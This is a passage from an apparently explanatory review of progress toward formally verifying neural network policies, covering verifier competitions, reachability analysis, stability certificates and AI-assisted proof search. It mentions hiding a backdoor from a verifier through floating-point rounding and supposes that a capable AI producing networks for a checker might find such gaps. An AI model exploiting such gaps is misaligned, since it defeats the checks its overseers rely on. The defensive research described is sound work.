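CIFAR-10 is an easy task with ten kinds of object, and the best ordinary networks get more than 99% of it right. Training for verifiability works, but it makes networks much less accurate, even when the guarantee covers only changes that a person would barely notice. The wide network was more accurate than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN proved less about it, and more than twice as many checks timed out. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming the bottleneck, because better training has limited value if nobody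 can prove the guarantee in a reasonable time.

### Transformers and frontier models

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The α,β-CROWN team contributed them and kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The team also replaced one standard component with a simpler one. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsettled.

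*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further, to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the predicted next word stays the same under small changes to the numbers inside the model. At one of the sizes of change tested, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. But the method approximates the model and multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. The researchers chose a factor of 2 because it left no false results in 450 tests, though a factor of 1.5 would have certified 54% of the samples. These tests are good evidence that the certified results are right, but they do not prove it.

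Frontier models are far larger. Most developers don't publish their models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the competition's largest vision transformer. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies and found that scaling to large and complex models is a persistent gap.

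Language models are hard to verify because of their size, and also because it is hard to say which inputs the property should cover. The competition's text classifiers are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A large language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes them as input. Researchers generate rephrasings of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains their numbers. The property is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A rephrasing they didn't generate may fall outside the box, in which case the property doesn't cover it. Although the researchers had trained the classifiers to be robust in these boxes, the property was false in 61% of the problems.

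### Wrong answers

The organisers recorded wrong answers from eight of the 13 verifiers. Agate gave 955 because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58. α,β-CROWN gave only one, on SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers hid counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss.

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such test for a claimed proof. They count a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof earns full points if no tool finds one. One entry, SobolBox, samples the network's outputs, searches for extremes, and reports the property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these results are unsound, but SobolBox still answered 84% of the ACAS Xu problems without a penalty, including 115 claimed proofs.

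The same doubt applies to the vision transformer results. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. But ACT settled only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its transformer result may reflect a bug rather than a breakthrough. The transformer set's creators removed the pictures for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

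### Rounding errors

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network that developers run. Most verification algorithms treat a network's sums as exact, but computers round after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it cannot store 100,000,001. If it does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Different hardware may add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs.

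Rounding caused disputes in the competition. Until 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the property's constraints by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. Now a counterexample's input must meet the constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but its answer does not count against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because their reference run also rounds.

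For an ordinary network, a small safety margin is usually enough to cover rounding errors. Rounding is a more serious problem if someone wants to deceive the verifier. Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can build a network with a backdoor that a supposedly complete verifier misses because of rounding errors. A capable AI that produces networks for a checker might also find such gaps. Sound rounding closes them, and the French tool PyRAT offers it on ordinary processors. Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs for this, ranging from single neurons to whole networks, each with a known correct verdict.

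### Proofs that another program can check

A branch-and-bound tool can turn its result into a certificate by writing down its splits and a short proof for each case. In the first example, to show that *y* cannot exceed 1.5 when *x* is positive, the tool assumes that it does and lists the facts for that case:

- *y* − 1.5 ≥ 0 (the assumption)
- *x* − *y* = 0 (the network)
- 1 − *x* ≥ 0 (the input range)

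Adding the three lines gives −0.5 ≥ 0, which is false, so the assumption is false. The case where *x* is negative works the same way. In general, each line may need to be multiplied by some number before the lines are added. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the lines contradict each other. A program needs only multiplication and addition to check the multipliers.

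Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, produces proofs of this kind. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for them in a language built for formal proofs, so that a bug in Marabou cannot make a false result pass. This is a small version of what davidad asked for in 2022, a certified branch-and-bound algorithm sped up by AI heuristics. The competition doesn't require proofs yet, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. Such a requirement would settle the question about ACT and make a verifier written by an AI as trustworthy as any other.

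Large networks make the checking difficult too. In a talk, Daggitt (2026) warned that just writing down a network in an interactive theorem prover can crash the prover, because even small networks have tens of millions of parameters. A verified checker for networks of that size would probably have to be a separate, efficient program.

### One step from every state

Most competition problems are local, like the ones about near-copies of a picture. No problem in the main track is about the probability of an event over many steps, such as a robot falling during a day of work.

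A check of a single step can still support a guarantee over time if it covers every state. Suppose a tool proves that from every state in some safe set, the policy's next action leads to a state in the same set. A robot that starts in the set then never leaves it. The control certificates in the table work this way. They combine the policy, the environment's rules and the safety condition in one network, so that an ordinary verifier can check them together. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems in a similar set on the stability of a simulated drone, and no other tool proved any of the properties.

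These problems come closest to what the feasibility hypothesis requires, but their networks are tiny. The drone network has 275 parameters, and the control certificates have at most about 4,000, with states described by two to six numbers. Their environments are also deterministic, so a proof shows that the system is safe or stable in the model but does not give a probability of failure.

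## Simulation experiments: policies proved safe in closed loop

In a closed loop, a robot's action changes what its sensors read next, and that reading determines its next action. The 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan reported that checking a policy in a closed loop worked only in simple environments. Researchers check policies this way by computing every state the system can reach, turning the policy into a finite model, or training a second network as a certificate.

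### Computing every reachable state

Suppose a robot starts 1.0 to 1.2 metres from the top of a staircase and covers half the remaining distance each second, so it never reaches the edge. One way to try to prove this is reachability analysis, which computes, for each second, a set containing every position the robot could be in.

The crudest version uses interval arithmetic, which ignores the link between the robot's position and its speed. For the first second, it subtracts a move of 0.5–0.6 metres from a distance of 1.0–1.2 metres and gets 0.4–0.7 metres. The true range is 0.5–0.6 metres, because only a robot that starts farther away makes the longer move. The error grows after the first second.

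| Seconds | True distance (m) | Interval arithmetic (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.15 | −0.20 to 0.475 |

After three seconds, the computed set includes positions beyond the edge, so the proof fails although the policy is safe.

Better tools keep the link by writing the starting distance as 1.1 + 0.1*e*, where *e* is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and expressing every later quantity in terms of the same *e*. After one second the distance is 0.55 + 0.05*e*, which is exact. With a neural network and curved motion in the loop, the expressions become polynomials with an allowance for approximation error. That allowance still builds up, so proofs are easier over short times and from small starting regions.

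ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition between verification tools, ran its category for neural controllers for the eighth time in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmark systems. The table gives some results for CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich.

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Simulated time | Result | Computing time |
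|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | proved | 3 s |
| Keep a rotating body out of unsafe orientations | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 3 s | proved | 5 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set altitude | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Steer a small vehicle to a goal | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | proved | 8 s |
| Drive round an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | proved | 412 s |
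| Drive round an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | proved | 2 s |
| Obey a speed limit while docking a spacecraft | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | not settled | 95 s |

CORA proved 14 of its 23 problems, found violations in seven and left two open. Before it reports a violation, it recomputes the failing run with sound methods, because an ordinary simulation can contain rounding errors.

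The obstacle task supports the feasibility hypothesis's claim that policies can be trained to be checkable. The two networks have the same size and do the same job, but the second was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the first. This is only one pair of networks in a four-variable world, but the second network still did its whole task, unlike the image classifiers in the last section.

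The docking task shows that a system with few variables can still be hard to verify. It has only four, and its equations of motion are linear, but its starting region is 36 metres wide in each direction, compared with 0.8 metres for the quadrotor, and its network is the largest in the table. The spacecraft behaves well in simulation, but the computed set grows until it is useless. On another task, balancing a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank each side of the starting region to 40% of its original length, which left less than 3% of the original volume.

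Simplifying the environment can also change the verdict. In one benchmark, an aircraft's collision-avoidance networks give the pilot advice, such as "do not climb", and the pilot then picks one of several accelerations. Some tools cannot follow every choice, so the organisers allow simplified versions in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the worst. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proves that there is no near miss if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but finds one if the pilot always picks the worst.

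These results are not yet the kind of bound Dalrymple wanted. The benchmarks allow for uncertainty about the starting state, and in one case for a tiny disturbance, but they contain no probabilities. A proof that covers five seconds also doesn't establish that the system is safe after that.

Controllers that steer by camera are even harder to verify, because a proof would need a description of everything the camera might see. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) avoids this by replacing the images with a "perception surrogate", a model that takes the robot's true state and some random hidden variables as inputs. The method divides the starting region into cells and first samples each one for runs that fail, which takes little compute and finds most failures. It then tries to prove the remaining cells safe by working forwards from the start and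 backwards from the unsafe states. The proof applies to a real camera only if the surrogate covers everything the camera can produce, which no verifier can establish from the surrogate alone.

### Turning a policy into a finite model

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) bound the chance of failure within a fixed number of steps. They divide a continuous environment into cells, work out which actions the network might choose in each cell, and build an MDP from the result. A probabilistic model checker then computes the bound.

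For example, suppose a robot moves forward if it is more than 2.5 metres from the stairs, and otherwise turns back. A forward move covers 1 metre, but with probability 10% the wheels slide and it covers 2.2 metres. In the cell from 2 to 3 metres, the network might choose either action, so the checker has to allow a forward move from 2 metres, where a slide would take the robot over the edge. The bound on the probability of a fall in the next move is therefore 10%. If the checker splits the cell at 2.5 metres, the robot always turns back in the nearer half, and in the farther half a slide still leaves it at least 0.3 metres from the edge, so the bound drops to zero.

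The 2020 method handled only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. The follow-up, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), covers policies that choose at random, which many RL algorithms train. It also replaces the boxes with more flexible shapes and improves how the method decides where to split. The paper appeared eleven months before Dalrymple's text.

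Another approach is to replace the network with something simpler. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy. A decision tree is a series of questions such as "is the ball left of the paddle?", and each path through it ends in an action, so a solver can translate it into logic directly. VIPER produced a tree that provably never loses a toy version of the video game Pong. The proof applies only to the tree, so the developer has to deploy the tree instead of the network. The tree performed as well as the network in these small tasks, but a tree this simple is unlikely to reproduce a large language model.

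If the environment is already finite, the checker does not need to analyze the network's internals. *COOL-MC* (2022) presents a tool that starts in the initial state, computes the policy's action there, adds every state that may follow, and repeats this for each new state until there are none left. The model checker Storm then checks the resulting Markov chain.

The number of states limits this method. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to treatment policies in an intensive-care model with hundreds of states. That model is small enough for PRISM or Storm to analyse every possible policy directly, but the paper notes that state explosion makes exhaustive analysis intractable in larger environments.

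### Language models as policies

The tool does not use the network's internals, so it also works for language models. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe each state in a prompt, ask the model for one action, and build the Markov chain from its answers. They tested five small open models in three environments. One is Frozen Lake, in which a player crosses a four-by-four grid of ice to reach a frisbee and slips sideways two times out of three. Another is a stock market game in which the player must avoid bankruptcy. The table compares some of the models with small networks that the team trained by RL.

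| Environment | Policy | States reached | Exact chance of failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 17 | 97% | 13 s |
| Frozen Lake | DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 17 | 98% | 4.2 hours |
| Frozen Lake | Mistral, 7 billion | 4 | 0% | 0.5 s |
| Frozen Lake | RL network | 14 | 18% | under 1 s |
| Stock market | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 691 | 15% | 11 min |
| Stock market | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 94 | 0% | 2 min |
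| Stock market | RL network | 130 | 0% | under 1 s |

Mistral's perfect score on the ice is misleading. Its policy reaches only four squares, and the shortest route to the frisbee passes through seven, so it avoids falling in but never reaches the frisbee. This policy would satisfy a specification that limits only the risk of falling in.

A model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times as large as the biggest network in the verification competition. But the competition tools prove that properties hold over a continuous range of inputs, while Gross and colleagues check a short list of prompts. Querying a reasoning model on 17 states took more than four hours, or about 15 minutes per state. DeepSeek-R1 did not finish the stock market case within five hours.

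The proofs also depend on three simplifications. The team fixed the random seed, so the same prompt always gets the same answer, whereas people normally use language models with random sampling. The models have no memory of earlier moves, and they receive a few exact numbers instead of messy text or images. In a third environment, where the model drives a taxi, the prompt gives only the position and fuel level, not the passengers.

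The models in this experiment are weak by today's standards, and a current one would surely fall into the water less often. But memory would still have to be left out. If a player has four possible moves and remembers the last ten, each square can have about a million different histories, and the model would have to be queried on every one that can occur. An agent that keeps pages of notes, as current ones do, is far beyond what this method can check. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), published in November, still uses environments written in PRISM and policies that choose one action based only on the current state.

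### Lyapunov functions

Some certificates have no time limit. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number, like height in a bowl, that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. A system that starts in the bowl can therefore only move towards the bottom.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a policy and a Lyapunov function *V* together. In every state *x* of a region around the goal *x*\*, three conditions must hold:

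- *V*(*x*\*) = 0;
- *V*(*x*) > 0 if *x* is not the goal;
- *V*(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) *V*(*x*), for some fixed κ > 0.

If κ is 0.1, *V* falls by at least a tenth at each step, so it drops below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. The region consists of the states inside a chosen box where *V* is below some level ρ, and the verifier must also prove that no step from the region leaves the box. Since *V* never rises, the system then stays in the region forever.

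Earlier methods required *V* to decrease everywhere in the box, which is too strict because a box around a hovering drone includes states from which no controller could recover. Yang and colleagues require *V* to decrease only where it is below ρ. In training for their drone, a quick search always found violations of the older condition but soon found none when they used the new one.

Dividing the work this way fits the feasibility hypothesis. During training, a low-compute search looks for states that violate the conditions and adds them to the training data. The sound but compute-intensive verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs only at the end.

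| System | Dimensions | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s |
| Pendulum that senses only its angle | 4 | 94 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| The same kind of drone, guided by six laser beams | 8 | 8.9 hours |

In the third and fifth systems, the policy cannot see the full state, so a second network estimates it, and the dimensions include that network's estimation errors. Partial observation makes a problem undecidable in general, as discussed in the theory section, but here the researchers chose the policy's memory and checked only that one policy. The laser beams are a step towards real sensors, and Yang and colleagues mention images and clouds of laser points as future goals.

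The drone's motion is deterministic, and the only uncertainty is where it starts. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that simplifies the problem further. The α,β-CROWN team replaced the equations of a similar drone with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. This removes the sines and cosines from the verification problem, but the proof then applies to the approximation rather than the original equations.

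### Certificates for random environments

In a random environment, bad luck can push a system uphill, so *V* can fall only on average. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one, such as the wealth of a gambler who plays games that are fair or worse. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), which appeared two months before the feasibility hypothesis, introduced a version for policies that must reach a target and avoid an unsafe region. For some numbers λ > 1 and ε > 0, *V* must meet four conditions:

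- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at most 1 in every starting state.
- *V* is at least λ in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where *V* is at most λ, its expected value after the next step is lower by at least ε.

The system then reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. *V* behaves like the gambler's wealth, which starts at no more than 1 and on average never grows. If the chance of ever reaching λ were above 1/λ, the expected wealth would be above 1, which is impossible. The run also cannot go on forever, because a quantity that loses ε per step on average would eventually become negative, so a run that never reaches λ must end in the target.

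Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor of seven tiles, with stairs at one end and its dock at the other. Each move takes it one tile towards the dock with probability 0.8 and one tile towards the stairs with probability 0.2.

| Tile | Stairs | 1 | 2 | 3 (start) | 4 | 5 | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

At the start, *V* is 1 and its expected next value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. *V* also decreases by a fifth on average from every other tile between the stairs and the dock. Since λ is 8, the chance of a fall is at most 1/8, or 12.5%. The true chance is about 1.5%.

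*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) proves a tighter bound from the same certificate. If *V* shrinks on average to γ times its value at each step, and the system needs at least *N* steps to reach the unsafe region, the chance of failure is at most γ<sup>*N*</sup>/λ. The robot needs at least three moves to reach the stairs, so its bound improves to 0.8³/8, or 6.4%. Choosing a *V* that shrinks to 0.3 of its value with each tile, instead of to half, lowers the bound to 2.0%.

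A continuous environment has too many states for a table, so *V* is a neural network. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023), a program samples states, trains the network to meet the conditions there, and uses a verifier to search for a state where they fail. If the verifier finds one, the program adds it to the samples and trains again. If the verifier proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate and the bound is sound. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) seeks the same kind of certificate, with a bound of the same form, for systems that change continuously under random noise. Its method can also train the policy along with the certificate.

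This is the closest existing match to the feasibility hypothesis, because it produces a trained neural policy with a proved limit on the probability that it ever fails. It assumes that the noise distribution is known exactly. If the noise were instead described by a credal set, the fourth condition would have to hold for every distribution in the set.

### Building long tasks from proved parts

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on a square floor divided into nine rooms. The agent must get from one corner room to the opposite one without touching the walls. The state is just two coordinates, and noise disturbs every move.

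The team first tried a single policy with a single certificate, but the policy sometimes hit a wall and the program found no certificate. They then split the task into trips between rooms, allowed up to four hours per trip, and trained a policy and a certificate for each. Some trips still failed, but three of the others form a complete route, with proved success rates of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. The proved rate for the whole route is their product, about 33%.

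Composition produced a valid guarantee where there had been none, and the program found the route itself. But 33% is a very weak bound for a task as simple as moving a dot around nine rooms. In the simulated runs the team plotted, the composed policy never touched a wall, so the low bound probably comes mostly from the proof rather than the policy. Longer routes weaken the bound further. Ten trips at 74% each would give a proved rate of 5%, and a proved rate of 99% over ten trips would need about 99.9% per trip.

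That method joins policies that act one after another. A power grid or a factory has parts that run at the same time and affect each other. Assume-guarantee reasoning, a standard technique in model checking, proves something about each part under an assumption about its inputs. The version of Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, requires two facts about each part:

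- If its state is safe and its input meets the assumption, its next state is safe.
- If its state is safe, its output meets the guarantee.

Suppose a robot's motor draws at most 2 amps as long as the battery supplies at least 11 volts, and the battery supplies at least 11 volts as long as the motor draws at most 2 amps. Although each guarantee depends on the other, together they prove that both limits always hold, because each part's output depends only on its present state. If both parts start in safe states, their first outputs are within limits. Each part's assumption about the other therefore holds for the first step, so both parts end that step in safe states, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

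In general, someone has to check that the guarantees of all the parts, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply the assumption of every part. Capucci and Myers prove that if this check passes, certificates combine correctly however the parts are wired together. They also prove that a system is safe if a simplified model that tracks it faithfully is safe. Their framework covers partially observable Markov processes and Lyapunov functions for systems of differential equations, so engineers could in principle mix several kinds of model in one proof.

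Dalrymple's plan needs this kind of mathematics for large world models. But Capucci and Myers present only a theory of how certificates combine. They report no experiments and leave practical tools to future work.

### The promised prototypes

Under the timetable in the 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan, researchers would run small proof-of-concept experiments in the third quarter of that year, and AI companies would start their own projects by the end of the year. One proposed demonstration was an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario".

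The co-author who later complained about the lack of prototypes noted that Dalrymple had skipped these first two stages when he became a programme director at ARIA. The co-author argued that if the Mario demonstration was easy, someone should have built it by then, and if it was hard, people needed to know that. Someone who had studied infra-Bayesian theory for half a year replied that they had no idea what the phrase could mean. That confusion is a worse sign than the delay, because nobody can build a demonstration that hasn't been defined. Another sceptic had urged early prototypes because they expected the prototypes to fail.

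ARIA later invited proposals for self-contained prototypes of its "Safeguarded AI" workflow, in increasingly advanced environments such as Atari games. An Atari game would be a good test because the program that runs it is an exact world model, so a failure could not be due to an inaccurate model. It would also be a big step up from the quadrotor proof, which covers 50 decisions. Five minutes of play at 60 frames per second is 18,000 frames. The Atari 2600 console's 128 bytes of working memory allow 2<sup>1024</sup> states, though a game visits only a tiny fraction of them.

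ARIA's grants have so far paid for theory, such as Capucci and Myers's work. VIPER's toy Pong player resembles what the call asked for, but it is older than the plan. Its designers also gave it the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers, so it did not have to read the screen. Separate experiments have produced policies trained together with their proofs, interval models of neural policies, and formally verified checkers. A convincing prototype would combine these in one game, with a credal set and a lower bound on the score.

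### How the frontier has moved since 2022

Researchers can now prove more kinds of properties, but the environments are still simple. For learned Lyapunov functions, Yang and colleagues report that earlier sound methods handled two dimensions, and in one case four. The project that reached four had also claimed to verify a six-dimensional aircraft model, but Yang and colleagues found that its verification code skipped part of the region, and the corrected code could not complete the proof. The move to eight dimensions in 2024 therefore doubled the previous maximum of four. The mistake is a practical reason for Dalrymple's demand that the checker itself be verified.

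Systems with 12 dimensions have been much harder to verify. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) concludes that even the strongest verifier is hard to scale to higher dimensions, because the bounds become too loose. On its hardest system, which has 12 dimensions, even a search for counterexamples, which is weaker than a proof, was not good enough. CORA's proof for a 12-variable quadrotor is consistent with this, because it covers only five seconds from a small starting region.

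*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes better bounds by using information about how a network's output curves, which greatly reduces the number of cases that branch and bound has to examine. Its test system is a six-variable quadrotor with linear equations of motion and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so a frontier method in 2026 is still being tested on about 1,400 parameters.

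Some of these experiments include randomness and others partial observation, but few combine the two. The developers of COOL-MC listed partially observable environments as future work in 2022, and its 2025 extension to language models still required policies without memory. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the current challenges in verifying learned systems: scalability, the limited range of properties the tools can express, and, for RL, building abstractions of the environment that are correct and useful.

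## Automation experiments: AI that searches for proofs

Kolly and Segerie expected checking to be mostly automatic. Full automation would cover writing the world model, writing the specification, and finding the proof that connects them.

An untrusted AI can find the proof, because a small trusted checker accepts or rejects whatever the AI proposes, as with the pair of numbers for the cleaning robot. Developers can also train the AI by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts a proof, without grading any proofs by hand. But no checker catches mistakes in the other two jobs, because a proof about a faulty world model can still be valid.

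### Neural certificates for circuits

The most direct test of AI in model checking comes from hardware design. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues trained small neural networks to serve as certificates for digital circuits. ARIA partly funded the work.

One of their examples is a controller for a buffer that holds up to seven packets of data. The controller fills the buffer one packet at a time, empties it, and repeats. To prove that the buffer will always become full again, however long the circuit runs, we can use a certificate that gives each state a number *V*.

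| State | Empty | 3 packets, filling | 6 packets, filling | Full | 6 packets, emptying | 3 packets, emptying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 11 |

*V* falls by one at each step until the buffer is full, then jumps back to 14. If the buffer never became full again, *V* would fall forever, which is impossible because *V* never drops below 1.

For a new circuit, the tool finds such a function in four steps:

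1. It turns the opposite of the property into an automaton that runs alongside the circuit and marks the steps at which *V* has to fall.
2. It simulates the circuit from random states with random inputs and records each pair of consecutive states.
3. It trains a network, with hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons, until *V* falls at every marked step in the data and never rises at the others.
4. It converts the network to whole-number arithmetic and asks a logic solver whether any single step of the circuit breaks these rules.

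The tool adds any such step to the data and trains again, as with the learned certificates for random environments. If the solver proves that no such step exists, the property holds for runs of any length, and the tool has shown this without listing the circuit's states.

The team tried 194 problems based on ten standard designs, with a five-hour limit on each. The neural method solved 180. A leading commercial tool solved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. The neural method was faster than both academic tools on 67% of the problems, at least ten times faster on 34%, and a hundred times faster on 4%. In less than eight minutes, it finished as many problems as nuXmv did in five hours. On one design, a graphics controller, training got stuck and the method solved none of the ten problems, while the commercial tool solved them all.

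Training was faster than the solver's check, itself a hard search, on 97% of the problems, so a better proposer would save little time on most of them. The result is still good evidence that learned certificates can beat hand-written algorithms developed over decades. But a circuit design is an exact model, and these properties contain no probabilities.

*NeuroAbs* (2026) instead uses GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, to rewrite parts of a circuit description in a simpler form. The solver Z3 then checks that each simplified part still allows everything the original could do, and ordinary model checkers run on the simplified circuit.

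### Proofs in mathematics

AI has made much faster progress on mathematical proofs. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into the proof language Lean by hand, and some proofs took the system up to three days. According to Lean's project timeline, *Nature* published the work in November 2025.

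Less than a year later, AI was proving major open conjectures. Avigad, Buzzard and five other leading Lean users (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. An AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, and Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes people rushing to check it. In December OpenAI released a Lean proof of a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is about when a space counts as an ordinary sphere.

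Verifying proofs has also become much faster. OpenAI used Lean to verify a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. That estimate multiplies 40 hours per textbook page by 20, which is a guess at how much longer a research page takes. The comparison is also between hours of human work and elapsed time, during which many computers may have been running. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, people would have needed about 13,000 hours.

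### Proofs about software

Software is closer to the feasibility hypothesis because a program, like a policy, has behavior. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports baseline results from the time of GPT-5. Researchers asked language models to fill in missing code and proofs, and gave the models the verifier's error messages as feedback. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests a newer model on designs written in TLA+, a language that engineers use for systems such as distributed databases.

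| Task | AI | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in Dafny, where a solver does much of the proof | all tested models combined | 82.2% |
| Programs in Rust, with the verifier Verus | all tested models combined | 44.3% |
| Programs in Lean | all tested models combined | 26.8% |
| TLA+ designs | GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 35.7% |
| TLA+ designs | GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | 44.3% |

These tasks are unusually relevant because a TLA+ design consists of states and steps, much like the input to a model checker. GPT-6.1 Sol had three attempts at each task, and its successful proofs averaged 504 lines at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost $329, or about $11 per solved task. The low-effort run cost $98, so each additional task solved at maximum effort cost nearly $40.

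*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that several other established benchmarks are close to saturation, and describes a pipeline that generates new tasks without human experts. The pipeline produced 2,045 Rust programs with Lean translations and 11,533 candidate specifications.

Agents have also verified whole systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how Claude agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to the machine code that runs on the processor. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers. Verifying the earlier kernel seL4 took a team of experts years. Researchers still guided the agents on xv6, writing 6,058 prompts, or about 59 a day. Most were short orders to finish a particular proof, but in the longer ones the researchers chose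 the abstraction the agent should use or rejected one it had proposed.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software, including encryption and the protocol behind secure web connections. The verifier proved 49,280 small statements about the code, and supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than in comparable verification by hand. For most of the code, the proofs rule out only run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list. Proofs that the code computes the right result cover only selected parts.

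### From programs to policies

These successes do not by themselves produce bounds on a neural policy, because a trained network lacks much of the structure that makes a program provable. A programmer divides a program into functions, each with a purpose, and a proof can follow the same divisions. A trained network has no such designed divisions, so a proof about it consists mostly of numerical bounds and case splits, possibly too many for any prover to write down.

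Software proofs also start from a world model designed to be exact. The xv6 proof relies on a formal description of the RISC-V processor, and a chip that departs from it is faulty, whereas a house does not come with such a description. Software proofs normally give a yes or a no, but the hypothesis requires numerical bounds on what happens under uncertainty.

The skills partly transfer. To verify a large program, an agent has to find, for each function, a contract that is true and strong enough to verify the functions that call it. Proofs about large world models need the same kind of contract between subsystems. Agents can also write verifiers, as Vibecheck's second place in the neural network competition showed. The results in mathematics and software therefore make it much more likely that AI can do the reasoning around a policy, but they are weaker evidence about the policy network itself.

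### Writing the world model

The 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan proposed training language models to write PRISM models. A PRISM model is a short program, and AI now writes short programs routinely. It is harder to know whether the PRISM model is right. Suppose an AI describes the cleaning robot but omits the possibility that it crashes on the way to its charger. The calculated worst-case crash probability is then 3.4% instead of 4.7%, and a checker would correctly confirm that the faulty model meets a 4% limit.

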